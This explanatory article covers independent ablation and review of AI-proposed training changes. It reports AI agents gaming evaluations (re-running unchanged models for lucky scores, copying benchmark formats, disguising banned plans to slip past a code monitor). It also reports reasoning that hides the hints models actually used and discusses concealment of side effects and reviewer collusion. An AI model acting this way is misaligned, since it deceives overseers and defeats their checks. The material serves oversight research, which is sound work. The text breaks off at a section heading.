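# Independent Ablations and Adversarial Review: Testing Whether an AI's Proposed Change Works for the Reason It Gives

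## What a stated mechanism is and why approval depends on it

Independent ablation and adversarial review are ways of checking an explanation. AI systems now suggest changes to how developers train and build other AI models, and they usually give a reason why each change works. The people who decide whether to adopt a change can measure how well it performs, but checking whether the reason is true takes different experiments, preferably run by someone other than the system that suggested the change.

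Such suggestions are no longer rare. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in September 2026 that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. It is harder to tell how much of the resulting progress comes from ideas that AI systems generated. In the RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that the leading laboratories publish no systematic figures on this. They also found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, so for now people still have proposals to approve or refuse.

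### One proposal and the words for it

Take an invented but ordinary case. A language model learns by adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. Normally every training example counts equally. An AI system suggests that some should count less: an example keeps a weight of 1 while the model's loss on it stays below a threshold, and its weight drops to 0.25 when the loss goes above. Training then minimises

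L = (1/N) × Σ wᵢℓᵢ

where N is the number of examples, ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and wᵢ is its weight. With the new rule the model scores 72.6 on a reasoning benchmark, against 71.2 without it. The AI system adds an explanation: examples with a high loss mostly carry wrong labels, and a model that gives them less weight stops memorising errors.

The AI system is the proposer, a term that also covers a person in the same role. The stated mechanism is the proposer's causal explanation of how the change produces its gain. The baseline is the run without the new weights, and a carelessly tuned baseline will make almost any change look better than it is. An ablation is an experiment that removes, disables or replaces one component and keeps the rest fixed, to see what that component contributes. For instance, an experimenter could keep the weights but assign them to examples at random.

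Two more terms concern whether the 1.4-point gain is real. A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the order of the examples, and two runs that differ only in their seed end with different scores. Suppose that scores vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 1.1 (0.8 × √2), and a useless change will show a gain of 1.4 or more about one time in nine. Averaging ten seeds on each side reduces that standard deviation to 0.36, and a useless change will then almost never show a gain that large. But proposers usually try more than one change. If an AI system tests twenty useless rules with a single run each, every one against a fresh baseline run, the chance that at least one shows such a gain is about nine in ten. A held-out test is an evaluation that the proposer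 neither saw nor optimised against, and it guards against the related problem of a rule that helps on only one benchmark.

Outsiders often lack the materials to repeat the comparison. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that do research with some autonomy. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but the seeds or execution traces for only 38%. The sample is small, though two independent coders agreed better on what developers had released than on the survey's more interpretive questions. According to the survey, a finished manuscript may contain no discovery for reasons that include weak baselines and results picked afterwards from many attempts.

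### Gain and reason

A gain can be real or not, and the stated reason for it can be right or wrong. These are the four combinations in the weighting example.

| | Reason right | Reason wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Gain real** | The score rises on new seeds and held-out tests because mislabelled examples count for less. | The score rises just as much, but because the weights make the training steps smaller. |
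| **Gain unreal** | The weights do reduce the memorising of wrong labels, but this does not help the score. The 1.4 points were luck. | The 1.4 points were luck, and most of the high-loss examples had correct labels all along. |

The lower left cell is slightly odd, because an explanation of how a change produces a gain cannot be wholly right when there is no gain. Only the part about what happens inside training can be true. That part may still be useful, since the idea might produce a gain on noisier data.

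Repeated seeds and held-out tests separate the upper row from the lower one, but they don't separate the two cells in the upper row. If a fifth of the examples lie above the threshold, the proposed rule lowers the average weight from 1 to 0.85. In the simplest form of training, multiplying every loss by 0.85 has the same effect as cutting the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, by 15%. The rule also changes how much examples count relative to each other, but it still includes a cut of this kind. If the baseline's learning rate was a little too high, that cut alone could account for the better score.

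Both accounts therefore predict a rise. Bayes' rule makes the consequence exact:

P(right | score) / P(wrong | score) = P(right) / P(wrong) × P(score | right) / P(score | wrong)

The last fraction is close to 1, so an approver who has seen the score should believe in the stated mechanism about as much as before. Running fifty more seeds or using a benchmark ten times the size would make the gain more certain but would not change that fraction. Evidence about the mechanism has to come from an observation for which the two accounts predict different results, such as the result of assigning the weights at random. The gain should then vanish if wrong labels are the cause, but most of it should remain if the cause is step size.

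*Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) presents a similar grid for AI agents that analysed a simulated particle detector. The title refers to the cell where the result is correct but the explanation is false.

### What an approver does with the reason

The score is enough for someone who only wants the 1.4 points, but an approver usually wants to know how the change will perform on cases that nobody has run yet.

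The most expensive of these is the larger model. Developers try out ideas on small models because they cannot afford to repeat a large training run for each one. The cause of a gain on the small model determines whether it carries over to the larger one. If wrong labels were the trouble, the gain should carry over to any model that learns from the same data. If the baseline took steps that were too large, the gain will disappear as soon as engineers tune the learning rate for the larger model, which they would do anyway.

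An approver also uses the stated reason to decide where to look for other changes in the model. The threshold catches every example with a high loss, which can include examples that are correct but rare. Text in a less common language may fall above it, as may the examples that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Discounting high-loss examples does little harm if they are mislabelled, but if many are just rare, the model learns less from them, and a reasoning benchmark won't show this. An approver who accepts the stated mechanism has little reason to check for it.

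The stated mechanism also helps the approver predict when the method will stop working. If the proposer's account is right, the rule should not help on a data set with clean labels, and it should become less effective late in training, once the model has memorised some of the wrong labels and their loss has dropped below the threshold. If the account is false, the approver will expect the method to fail under the wrong conditions. Eulig makes the same point about scientific claims in general, arguing that an agent whose mechanism is wrong cannot predict where its claim breaks down.

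An approver can test a change directly on the larger model, the refusals and the clean data without knowing why it works, but has to rely on the stated reason for any condition that nobody thought to test. When Anthropic had AI agents develop alignment training methods, the best ones held up on benchmarks that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nobody had to establish why they worked to find that out. But Anthropic's researchers also cautioned that they had rejected methods only for damage to a limited, predetermined set of capabilities, so the accepted methods may have damaged others. Where direct tests run out, a false reason is worse than none, because it leads the approver to choose tests that miss the problem. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, but they had decades of patients to learn from,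 while a developer may train its largest model only once.

### Error, rationalisation and concealment

An explanation can be at fault in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest case is sincere error, in which the proposer's explanation is consistent with all of its own working but is false. ("Sincere" here doesn't imply that an AI system has beliefs, or that it lacks them.) Human researchers often make this mistake too.

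In the second case, the proposer chose the rule for a reason other than the one it gives. Perhaps it tried forty weighting rules, kept the one with the best score, and wrote the explanation about wrong labels afterwards. That explanation misdescribes how the proposer arrived at the rule, but it may still correctly describe how the rule works.

The third is deliberate concealment. The proposer's working shows that the rule will weaken refusals, but the proposer leaves this out of the explanation so that the approver will not find it. Everything in the explanation may still be accurate.

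The second fault is common, at least under test conditions. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured it in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also rewarded a model during training for following hints that pointed to wrong answers. It learned to follow them on more than 99% of questions, but in most of the test settings its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

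Those figures need care because both models date from early 2025, and a hint on a multiple-choice question is so easy to use that a model need not write anything down. In a long research task, a model has to do more of the work in the text. Anthropic reported that the attempts of a much later model, Claude Opus 4.8, to cheat at research still tended to appear in its reasoning, but warned that this might not hold for future models. Still, the 2025 result is enough to show that an approver cannot find the stated mechanism in the proposer's reasoning and conclude that this is why the proposer chose the change.

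An ablation tests whether an explanation is true of the trained system, not whether it is sincere. A sincere error will fail a good ablation, while a rationalisation that happens to be true will pass. It should pass, because the approver needs to know how the weights work, not how the proposer arrived at the idea. Concealment is harder to catch. If the weights raise the score by discounting wrong labels, as the proposer wrote, the ablation will confirm it, and the weakened refusals will go unnoticed unless someone looks for them separately. The faults can also mix within one piece of work. In Eulig's study, an agent rejected a false assumption that he had planted, on good evidence, and then defended its own choice with claims that its own tables refuted.

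### Human approval as a rule

Several public texts would make human consent a condition of AI-made improvement. The best known is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out of a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) between Chinese and Western scientists. It proposes a ban on AI systems that can replicate or upgrade themselves without "explicit human approval" and help. It puts the burden of proof on developers, who should show through rigorous evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will not cross this line. Such evidence would establish that a system cannot improve itself without approval, but the statement leaves open what a person should know before approving.

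Later texts leave this open too. CeSIA and The Future Society's *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign for an international agreement, gives the example of a ban on systems that can significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization", but its organisers endorse no specific red line. In September 2026 the leaders of Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada and other countries signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. They asked for human direction, oversight and control of AI, mandatory testing before deployment, and independent evaluators with enough access to assess risks, but set no rule for approving an improvement that an AI system proposes.

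Three days later, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) went further on who should do the testing. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or build their successors.) The three organisations objected that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits. They wanted an independently verified threshold and auditors who decide the scope of tests themselves. This resembles an independent ablation, which someone other than the proposer designs and runs. But the statement concerns whole systems and incidents, so the checks it proposes could miss a single training change that has a plausible stated reason.

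OpenAI has come closest to stating the underlying worry in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, a post of 21 September 2026 warning that people could become "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand" (quoted in Mint's *AI could become 'a danger to people'*). In the post, the company listed finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop among its aims. It made a more concrete proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Reliable monitoring would help an approver notice that refusals had weakened, but it would not show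 whether the weighting rule works for the reason the proposer gave.

So a person could comply with the approval clauses in these texts by reading a convincing paragraph and agreeing to it. An approval that rests on more than that needs a series of tests, and their order matters. The approver first needs a written, falsifiable claim and confirmation that the code does what the claim describes. The next step is to ablate the component that supposedly causes the gain. For this, the approver needs to know what past ablations have found, how ablations can mislead, and who should design and run them. The stated mechanism then has to predict results in conditions that nobody used to justify it. A search for side effects follows, because a true explanation can be incomplete. Adversarial reviewers, human or AI, then examine the whole proposal. If a reviewer is an AI, someone must also check whether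 it shares the proposer's errors or cooperates with the proposer.

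## Writing the claim down and checking that the code matches it

An ablation can test an explanation only if the experimenter knows the explanation's claim about the ablated component and knows that the program contains the component as described.

A small discrepancy between the formula and the code can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the proposer's formula for the weighting rule divides the weighted loss by the number of examples, but its code divides by the sum of the weights. In the code, the average weight is then effectively 1 rather than 0.85, so the rule doesn't shrink the training steps. An outside experimenter rebuilds the rule from the formula, assigns the weights at random, and finds that most of the gain remains, because the rebuilt version takes smaller steps. The experimenter will then reject the explanation about wrong labels based on a program the proposer never ran.

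### A claim that a result could refute

Almost any result fits the proposer's explanation about wrong labels. If random weights kept half of the gain, the proposer could answer that the other half came from the labels. A testable version names the component, the intermediate quantity that it should change, the direction and size of the effect, and the result that would refute the claim. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

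| Part of the claim | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Component | The weight of 0.25 on examples whose loss is above the threshold |
| Intermediate quantity | The share of mislabelled training examples for which the trained model repeats the wrong label |
| Direction and size | The share falls from 60% to 30%, and the benchmark score rises by 1.4 points |
| Refuting result | Random weights keep more than 0.7 points of the gain, or the share stays above 45%, or people who check 400 high-loss examples find wrong labels in fewer than half |

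The intermediate quantity is included because an ablation can remove a gain as predicted even when the proposed explanation is wrong. For example, the high-loss examples might be garbled text with correct labels, and discounting them might help only by making training more stable. Random weights would still remove the gain, as the proposer predicted, but people checking the labels would find few errors.

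How well the 0.7-point cut-off works depends on the noise between seeds. Suppose the true gain is 1.4 points and the experimenter averages ten seeds on each side. If all of the gain comes from the wrong labels, random weights will still seem to keep more than 0.7 points about one time in forty. If none of it does, they will seem to keep less than 0.7 points equally rarely. With a single run on each side, each mistake would happen more than a quarter of the time. The cut-off also has to be set before the result is known, because a proposer who has seen a remaining gain of 0.6 or 0.8 points can find a reason to move the cut-off in favour of the claim.

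Automated research systems do leave out the intermediate quantity. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, give an example from their own system, XCIENTIST. XCIENTIST claimed that a technique called adaptive loss balancing made training more stable. The records held final errors and loss histories, but no definition or comparison of stability, which is a different property from a lower final error.

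A system can name the quantity it aims to improve at the start and still fail to account for it in the final claim. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which The AI Scientist, an automated research system from Sakana, set out to reduce the computing resources needed to train a neural network while maintaining accuracy. Accuracy rose, but so did resource use, and the manuscript still presented the result as improved training efficiency.

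### Freezing the claim before the run

Researchers in medicine and psychology guard against this by preregistration, which means filing their hypothesis and planned analysis before they collect the data. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study from August 2026, applied a similar rule to AI proposers.

The proposers were agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. In the main runs, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, trying to reduce one alignment failure, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), in an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and the agents shared a forum and a leaderboard. Across all runs, they proposed 1,601 methods.

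Before training, an agent had to write a "mini-paper" without results. The paper explained why the failure arises and why the proposed mechanism should address it, cited at least five earlier works, gave the training loss as an equation, and described the data and settings. It also declared any use of outside models or benchmark data. The system then froze the text under a permanent identifier and reused it word for word when posting the result.

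Two monitors checked the method before it ran. The first, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and looked for three banned shortcuts: training data distilled from the agent or another frontier model, benchmark data in any form, and data generated by a larger model. Any of these could raise the score without the method deserving credit. The second monitor compared the mini-paper with the code. It rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper omitted a detail needed to reproduce the run.

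Approval applied only to that exact code, so any edit required a new review. A separate evaluator scored the trained model only if its code had been approved, and a pass/fail check of the model's general capabilities accompanied the score. The evaluator kept the held-out data under a user account that the agents' process could not read.

An earlier version of the paper, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, includes a sample mini-paper on sycophancy. The target model answers a question and a scripted user objects. The same model then writes one continuation that keeps its answer and one that gives in. Training on these pairs uses direct preference optimisation, which minimises

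−log σ( β log [π(k|x) / π₀(k|x)] − β log [π(g|x) / π₀(g|x)] )

Here x is the conversation so far, k is the continuation that keeps the answer, and g is the one that gives in. π is the probability the model in training assigns to a continuation, and π₀ is the probability a frozen copy of the original model assigns to it. The logistic function σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The loss falls as the model makes k more likely relative to g. The stated mechanism is that imitating good answers never makes giving in less likely, so the habit returns on new questions.

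This is much better than the paragraph about wrong labels. It specifies a component (the continuations that give in), an intermediate quantity (their probability relative to the others) and a direction. But it doesn't include the size of the expected effect or a result that would refute the claim, and the required sections of a mini-paper don't include either. A refuting result would be easy to add. If a model trained only on the continuations that keep the answer resists pressure on new questions as well as one trained on the pairs, the other half of each pair was not needed.

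Freezing the paper stops an agent from rewriting its explanation to suit the score. It does not test the mechanism, because the evaluator gives a method the same score whether its explanation is true or false. It also does not make the explanation independent of earlier results. The agents read the leaderboard before each proposal, and in the main runs they tried between 44 and 221 methods per failure. An agent writing the hundredth mini-paper could have seen 99 scores. If its method is a small variation on the current leader, much of its explanation accounts for a result that already exists.

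### Cheating in the August study

After each run, a third monitor searched the agents' full working, including their written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed whatever it flagged. Chen and colleagues counted 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as attempts to cheat. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, which is the same problem as testing twenty useless rules and keeping the best. In 10 it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in 8 it disguised a banned plan to get past the review. Some cases fit more than one category. Only one attempt, a lucky re-run, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was among the methods the researchers reported.

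The eight disguised plans matter most here because the agent worded its description of each to get past the monitor. The count includes only what the third monitor caught. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so 2.4% is a poor guide to what a more determined proposer would do.

### How well a model can compare text and code

Language models still miss many of the mismatches the second monitor would need to find. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 real mismatches between published papers and their code, most of them in AI research, from bug trackers and reproduction studies. It gave 22 language models the papers and code and asked them to list discrepancies. The two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7%. False alarms were less of a problem. When the researchers checked reports that matched no known discrepancy,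 94% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 86% of those from GPT-5 were correct. An approver should therefore take a reported mismatch seriously, but the absence of a report is only weak evidence that the code matches the claim.

The models did best when the code lacked a step that the paper described. They did worse when the paper and the code differed in logic, and worst when the code contained an important step that the paper left out. A model can check the code for each step in the paper, but code is full of details that no paper needs to mention, and the model has to judge which of them matter. The hardest kind of mismatch to detect is also the most dangerous for a stated mechanism. If the code for the weighting rule also lowers the learning rate and the description doesn't mention it, the lower rate could account for the whole gain.

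Newer systems do better by searching in both directions. *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had some agents list the claims in a paper and look for them in the code, while others listed notable steps in the code and looked for them in the paper. On the same 92 cases, a single GPT-5.4 agent found 58.7% of the mismatches. The full system found 80.4%, and 94% of its reports were correct. Across four underlying models, the improvement was largest for steps that the paper omits.

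A simpler version of the two-way search found 75%, but only 74% of its reports were correct. Some of its agents reported trivial details. Others read a specific implementation into a vague sentence and objected that the code did something else. The full system filters out the trivial details and makes the agents return to the paper for a more exact description. A proposer who writes a precise claim saves the monitor some of this work.

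Anthropic's monitor probably had an easier job than the models tested on SciCoQA, because it checked one self-contained program against a paper written for the purpose. A typical SciCoQA codebase has about 39,000 tokens, and the models missed more as the material got longer. But the researchers who wrote those published papers were not trying to fool anyone. If a monitor catches a given mismatch 80% of the time, and a proposer may reword the paper and resubmit, the proposer will get the mismatch through within three attempts about half the time (1 − 0.8³ = 0.49), assuming that the misses are independent.

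Code that matches the claim may still not work. Baumgärtner and Gurevych left ordinary bugs out of their test set because a program can follow a paper's method and still contain errors.

### Claim drift

Code that matches the text at first can also stop matching it later. In another AI Scientist case that Rasheed and colleagues recount, the plan was to run cross-validation, which tests a method on several divisions of the data, and to repeat it with different numbers of parts. After later edits, the code effectively tested only one of those numbers, but the write-up still described them all. The program ran without trouble, and a log of its actions alone would not have shown that the claim was no longer supported.

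Wang and colleagues call this kind of mismatch claim drift, provided that someone still presents the claim as supported. They check three relations:

- **Evidence to idea:** the cited source contains the finding that the proposer attributes to it, under the same conditions.
- **Idea to implementation:** the design that gets credit for a result is the design that ran.
- **Experiment to claim:** the completed experiments support what the claim credits, how far it reaches and how certain it sounds.

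Their formal definition, for a claim c at a given stage of the research, is

Drift(c) ⇔ c ∈ A and r(c, B(c)) = 0 for at least one r ∈ R(c)

A is the set of claims accepted as supported at that stage. B(c) is the set of records cited for the claim, such as sources, designs, code and results. R(c) is the subset of the three relations that the claim's wording requires, and r equals 1 if the relation holds and 0 if it fails. A hypothesis cannot drift, because nobody has accepted it yet. A design change is not drift if the proposer updates the claim to match.

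Missing records often prevent an auditor from telling whether a relation holds. Wang and colleagues therefore count drifted claims (D) and unverifiable ones (U) separately and report the audit rate (D + U) / N, where N is the number of claims that need the relation. They used a language model to audit XCIENTIST and three other automated research systems on three tasks: memory for AI agents, traffic forecasting, and neural networks that solve physics equations. The percentages below are the lowest and highest audit rates across the three tasks, and the last two columns give totals across all tasks and relations.

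| System | Evidence to idea | Idea to implementation | Experiment to claim | Drifted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 8.3–16.7% | 4.1–8.6% | 3.6–7.5% | 3 of 362 | 26 of 362 |
| EvoScientist | 50.0–88.9% | 37.5–88.9% | 11.1–47.4% | 1 of 111 | 56 of 111 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 66.7–87.5% | 54.5–100% | 38.1–50.0% | 6 of 111 | 65 of 111 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 37.5–87.5% | 41.7–100% | 10.0–47.6% | 7 of 122 | 51 of 122 |

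XCIENTIST had the lowest rate in all nine comparisons, but most of the difference came from unverifiable records. Its rate of confirmed drift was about the same as EvoScientist's, with three cases in 362 for XCIENTIST and one in 111 for EvoScientist. XCIENTIST's developers designed it to keep the records this audit looks for, and the audit checked each system against its own claims rather than a common set.

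In a second pass, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra web access and had it reassess all 198 unverifiable records. It found drift in 1 of XCIENTIST's 26 and in 34 of the other systems' 172. Including the cases already confirmed, drift occurred in 4 of 362 records for XCIENTIST (1%) and 48 of 344 for the others (14%). Some of the unverifiable records were therefore real mismatches, though most of the claims behind them turned out to have support.

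Human reviewers examined 20 selected records and kept 14 (70%) of the automated labels. They changed five others from unverifiable to supported after finding run records or results that the automated audit had lacked. The audit had marked a sentence in the remaining record as drifted, but the reviewers decided that it cited earlier work only as general motivation. Because the reviewers had more evidence than the audit, the 70% does not measure how often a person and a model agree on the same material.

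Individual cases show how ordinary these failures are. AI-Scientist-v2 concluded that loss balancing helped slightly on one physics problem and hurt on two others. The configuration files showed that the system had swapped the runs with and without balancing, so the results were the opposite of what it had concluded. For one EvoScientist result, the auditors had copies of the source code with matching digital fingerprints, but nothing linked those copies to the code that had run. Anthropic's rule of approving and scoring one exact version of the code would provide that link.

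In the example closest to an ablation, an AI-Scientist-v2 run proposed a plug-in for an existing model, but the code implemented a separate model that replaced it. Any score from that run measures the replacement, so the plug-in remains untested. An early version of XCIENTIST's own traffic forecaster had the same problem. The task was to add corrections to the predictions of an existing model, Graph WaveNet. The first candidate replaced Graph WaveNet instead, and its average error was 1.723, compared with 1.588 for the original. Someone who believed the description would have concluded that corrections make the forecasts worse. Later versions restored Graph WaveNet and changed only the correction, and the final one reduced the error to 1.556.

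One part of that correction was a filter meant to remove information that Graph WaveNet already captured. XCIENTIST wrote down in advance that it would test the filter against a version that let everything through, with Graph WaveNet and the other named components held fixed. The filter made little difference, and XCIENTIST replaced it.

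## How to ablate the component said to cause the gain

An experimenter who has a written claim and matching code can test the component that the proposer credits with the gain. There are five main designs for this test, and a result from one cannot replace a result from another.

Suppose the proposer of the weighting rule also gives the model extra steps to refine a draft before it answers. The combined method beats the baseline. The proposer still credits the weights, which supposedly stop the model from memorising wrong labels.

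| Design | In the example | Question | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the component from the full method | Keep the refinement steps but weight all examples equally | Does the method need the component? | Necessity |
| Add it alone to the baseline | Use the weights without the refinement steps | Does the component produce a gain by itself? | Sufficiency |
| Replace it with a matched control | Give the low weights to randomly chosen examples | Does the gain depend on the property that the proposer names? | Mechanism |
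| Vary its strength | Lower the weights to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 | Does the gain grow as the explanation predicts? | Mechanism, weakly |
| Block or set the intermediate quantity | Control directly how many wrong labels the model memorises | Does the gain arise by the stated route? | Mechanism |

### Removal and addition

According to Krishnamachari's (2026) tutorial *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, most papers either remove or add components one at a time. Both designs require few runs, but they can give misleading results when components overlap or depend on each other.

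Removing a component tests whether it is necessary given everything that remains. If two components do the same job, removing either one may cause almost no drop. For example, *ModelLens* (2026) describes a system for choosing a model for a task, which reads each candidate model's name and description. Each helped a good deal on its own but added much less when the other was present, because the two carry overlapping information. Someone who only removed features one at a time would underrate both. Testing a component by adding it alone can miss its value in a different way, because a component that does nothing alone may still be essential to the full method.

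If the proposed change is to training, removing a component means retraining the model without it. Switching off part of a finished model takes much less compute, but the rest of the model has learned to work with that part, so the drop in performance combines what the part contributed with the damage from its sudden absence. The experimenter also has to choose what replaces the part's output. Many researchers set it to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, not a neutral one. Common alternatives are the part's average output or its output on a different input.

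### Matched controls

A matched control, or placebo, replaces the component with something that uses the same compute, parameters or data but lacks the property said to cause the gain. For example, the random weights suggested earlier discount the same number of examples by the same amount, but without regard to the loss.

The experimenter has to decide what to hold fixed. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) gives a careful example, in which a model learns from a teacher model's one-word answers. The control runs use the same prompts, vocabulary, number of examples, data order, optimiser and number of updates, and differ only in which answer goes with which prompt. In the strictest control, every word also appears exactly as often as in the real data, but half the prompts get an answer other than the teacher's.

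Some mismatches between an ablation and its control are harder to notice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) concerns models that misbehave widely after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The researchers blocked a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that they believed carried the effect. As a control, they blocked the same number of random directions in the same layers. They acknowledge that the random directions carry far less of the model's activity, so the comparison can't show whether these particular directions matter or whether blocking any heavily used directions would have a similar effect. They also drew the random directions only once, so repeating the training with new seeds did not show how much the control's result might vary with the choice of directions.

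Random weights have a similar flaw. Examples with a high loss usually produce larger gradients, so down-weighting them shrinks the training steps more than down-weighting a random fifth of the data. A closer control would also lower the learning rate until its average step is the same size as under the proposed change.

When several random substitutes do nearly as well as the named component, the claim about that component needs to be narrower. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) examined which parts of a language model's weights account for its medical specialisation. Ten random selections of weights, matched for size or amount of change, did nearly as well as the parts the researchers had identified. The researchers concluded that the identified parts were partly sufficient for the effect but were not its only location.

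A matched control can also isolate timing. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested warnings for AI agents whose tools fail without an error message. One group of runs got the warning when the failure occurred, and the placebo group got the same text at the next suitable result. Over 57 tasks and two models, completion was 0.88 percentage points higher with correct timing than with the placebo, with a 95% interval from −4.39 to 6.14. Warning the agents after every tool result raised completion by 14 and 21 points over no warnings. Frequent warnings may therefore help, but the experiment gives little evidence that they work by arriving at the right moment.

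### Strength and the intermediate quantity

A gain that grows with the strength of the component is often weak evidence for the mechanism, because the rival explanation predicts the same trend. If a fifth of the examples lie above the threshold, lowering their weight to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 lowers the average weight to 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. The training steps shrink each time, so the score could rise steadily even if wrong labels were irrelevant. The remedy is to run the matched control at every strength and see whether the two curves separate. *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (2026) does this for models that predict how objects move, comparing the trend with random interventions of equal size.

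The most direct test of a mechanism is to intervene on the intermediate quantity, which here is the share of wrong labels that the model memorises. To block the proposed mechanism, the experimenter restores full weight to the mislabelled examples but still discounts the other high-loss ones. If the explanation is right, the gain should disappear. To reduce memorisation directly, the experimenter discounts only the mislabelled examples, whatever their loss, and most of the gain should return. Both experiments require knowing which labels are wrong, so they take more work than the other designs.

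Ablations also rest on assumptions. Restoring full weight to some examples makes the training steps larger again, so the gain might disappear because of the larger steps. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state such assumptions whenever they make causal claims about the inside of a model, including the assumptions that an ablation removes all of its target and does not activate another route to the same behaviour. They recount an experiment in which researchers changed the internal direction thought to carry a feature, and the model's behaviour changed as expected, but changing a direction at right angles to it had the same effect. None of the ten interpretability papers they audited had a section setting out its assumptions. A further audit of 30 papers also found none, although its two coders worked from titles and abstracts.

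### The arithmetic with two components

Call the weighting rule A and the extra refinement steps C. These invented scores are averages over several seeds:

| | Without C | With C |
|---|---|---|
| **Without A** | 60.0 | 63.1 |
| **With A** | 60.4 | 64.0 |

The full method gains 4.0 points. Removing each component in turn gives

drop without A = 64.0 − 63.1 = 0.9

drop without C = 64.0 − 60.4 = 3.6

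The drops add up to 4.5, which is more than the whole gain. The excess is the interaction, the amount by which the two components together exceed the sum of their separate effects:

interaction = 64.0 − 60.4 − 63.1 + 60.0 = 0.5

A adds 0.4 points alone and 0.9 alongside C. Removing either component when both are present also removes the extra half point, so both drops include it. If the experimenter only added each component separately to the baseline, the gains would be 0.4 for A and 3.1 for C, and neither would include the half point.

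Shapley shares, which come from game theory, divide the gain without double counting. The experimenter averages a component's contribution over every order in which the components could join the baseline. For n components the share of component i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other components, |S| is the number of components in the set, and v is the score. With two components there are only two orders, so

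share of A = (0.4 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.65

share of C = (3.1 + 3.6) / 2 = 3.35

These add up to 4.0. They are a convention for dividing credit and contain no evidence beyond the four scores. An approver who has already decided to keep the refinement steps and wants to know what the weights add should use 0.9, not 0.65.

None of these figures says why A helps. Suppose the experimenter now replaces A with random weights, keeps C, and gets 63.9. The drop of 0.9 then splits into two parts:

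effect of discounting any examples at all = 63.9 − 63.1 = 0.8

effect of discounting the high-loss ones = 64.0 − 63.9 = 0.1

The proposer explained a 4-point gain in terms of wrong labels, but the property that this explanation depends on accounts for only 0.1 points. Most of the gain came from the refinement steps. Outside researchers reported the same pattern for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a puzzle-solving network from 2025.

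### More than two components

A full factorial experiment tests every combination of components, so k components need 2ᵏ configurations. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers add to AI agents: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The main setting used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark scored from 0 to 1. Tool use had a Shapley share of +0.177, and planning had −0.029. Over ten seeds, the agent with tools alone scored 0.233, while the agent with all five components scored 0.177.

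A complete grid doesn't correct mistakes in how the experimenter defined the components. In Liu's experiment, the tool instructions included directions for submitting an answer, so removing "tool use" removed those directions too. This partly explains why every configuration without tool use scored below 0.1.

In the single-seed grid, the same component also seemed to hurt or help depending on which others were present. Structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.068 when Liu added it to tools alone, but raised it by 0.094 when planning and reflection were also present. Much of this may be noise, because over ten seeds the loss with tools alone shrank to 0.018, too small to distinguish from zero, and the four-component agent's score fell from 0.254 to 0.170.

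When there are too many components to test all 2ᵏ combinations of k components, a fractional design tests a chosen subset. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four components in 8 configurations instead of 16. These 8 configurations separate each component's own effect from the interactions between pairs of components, but they cannot fully separate those interactions from one another.

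### How many seeds

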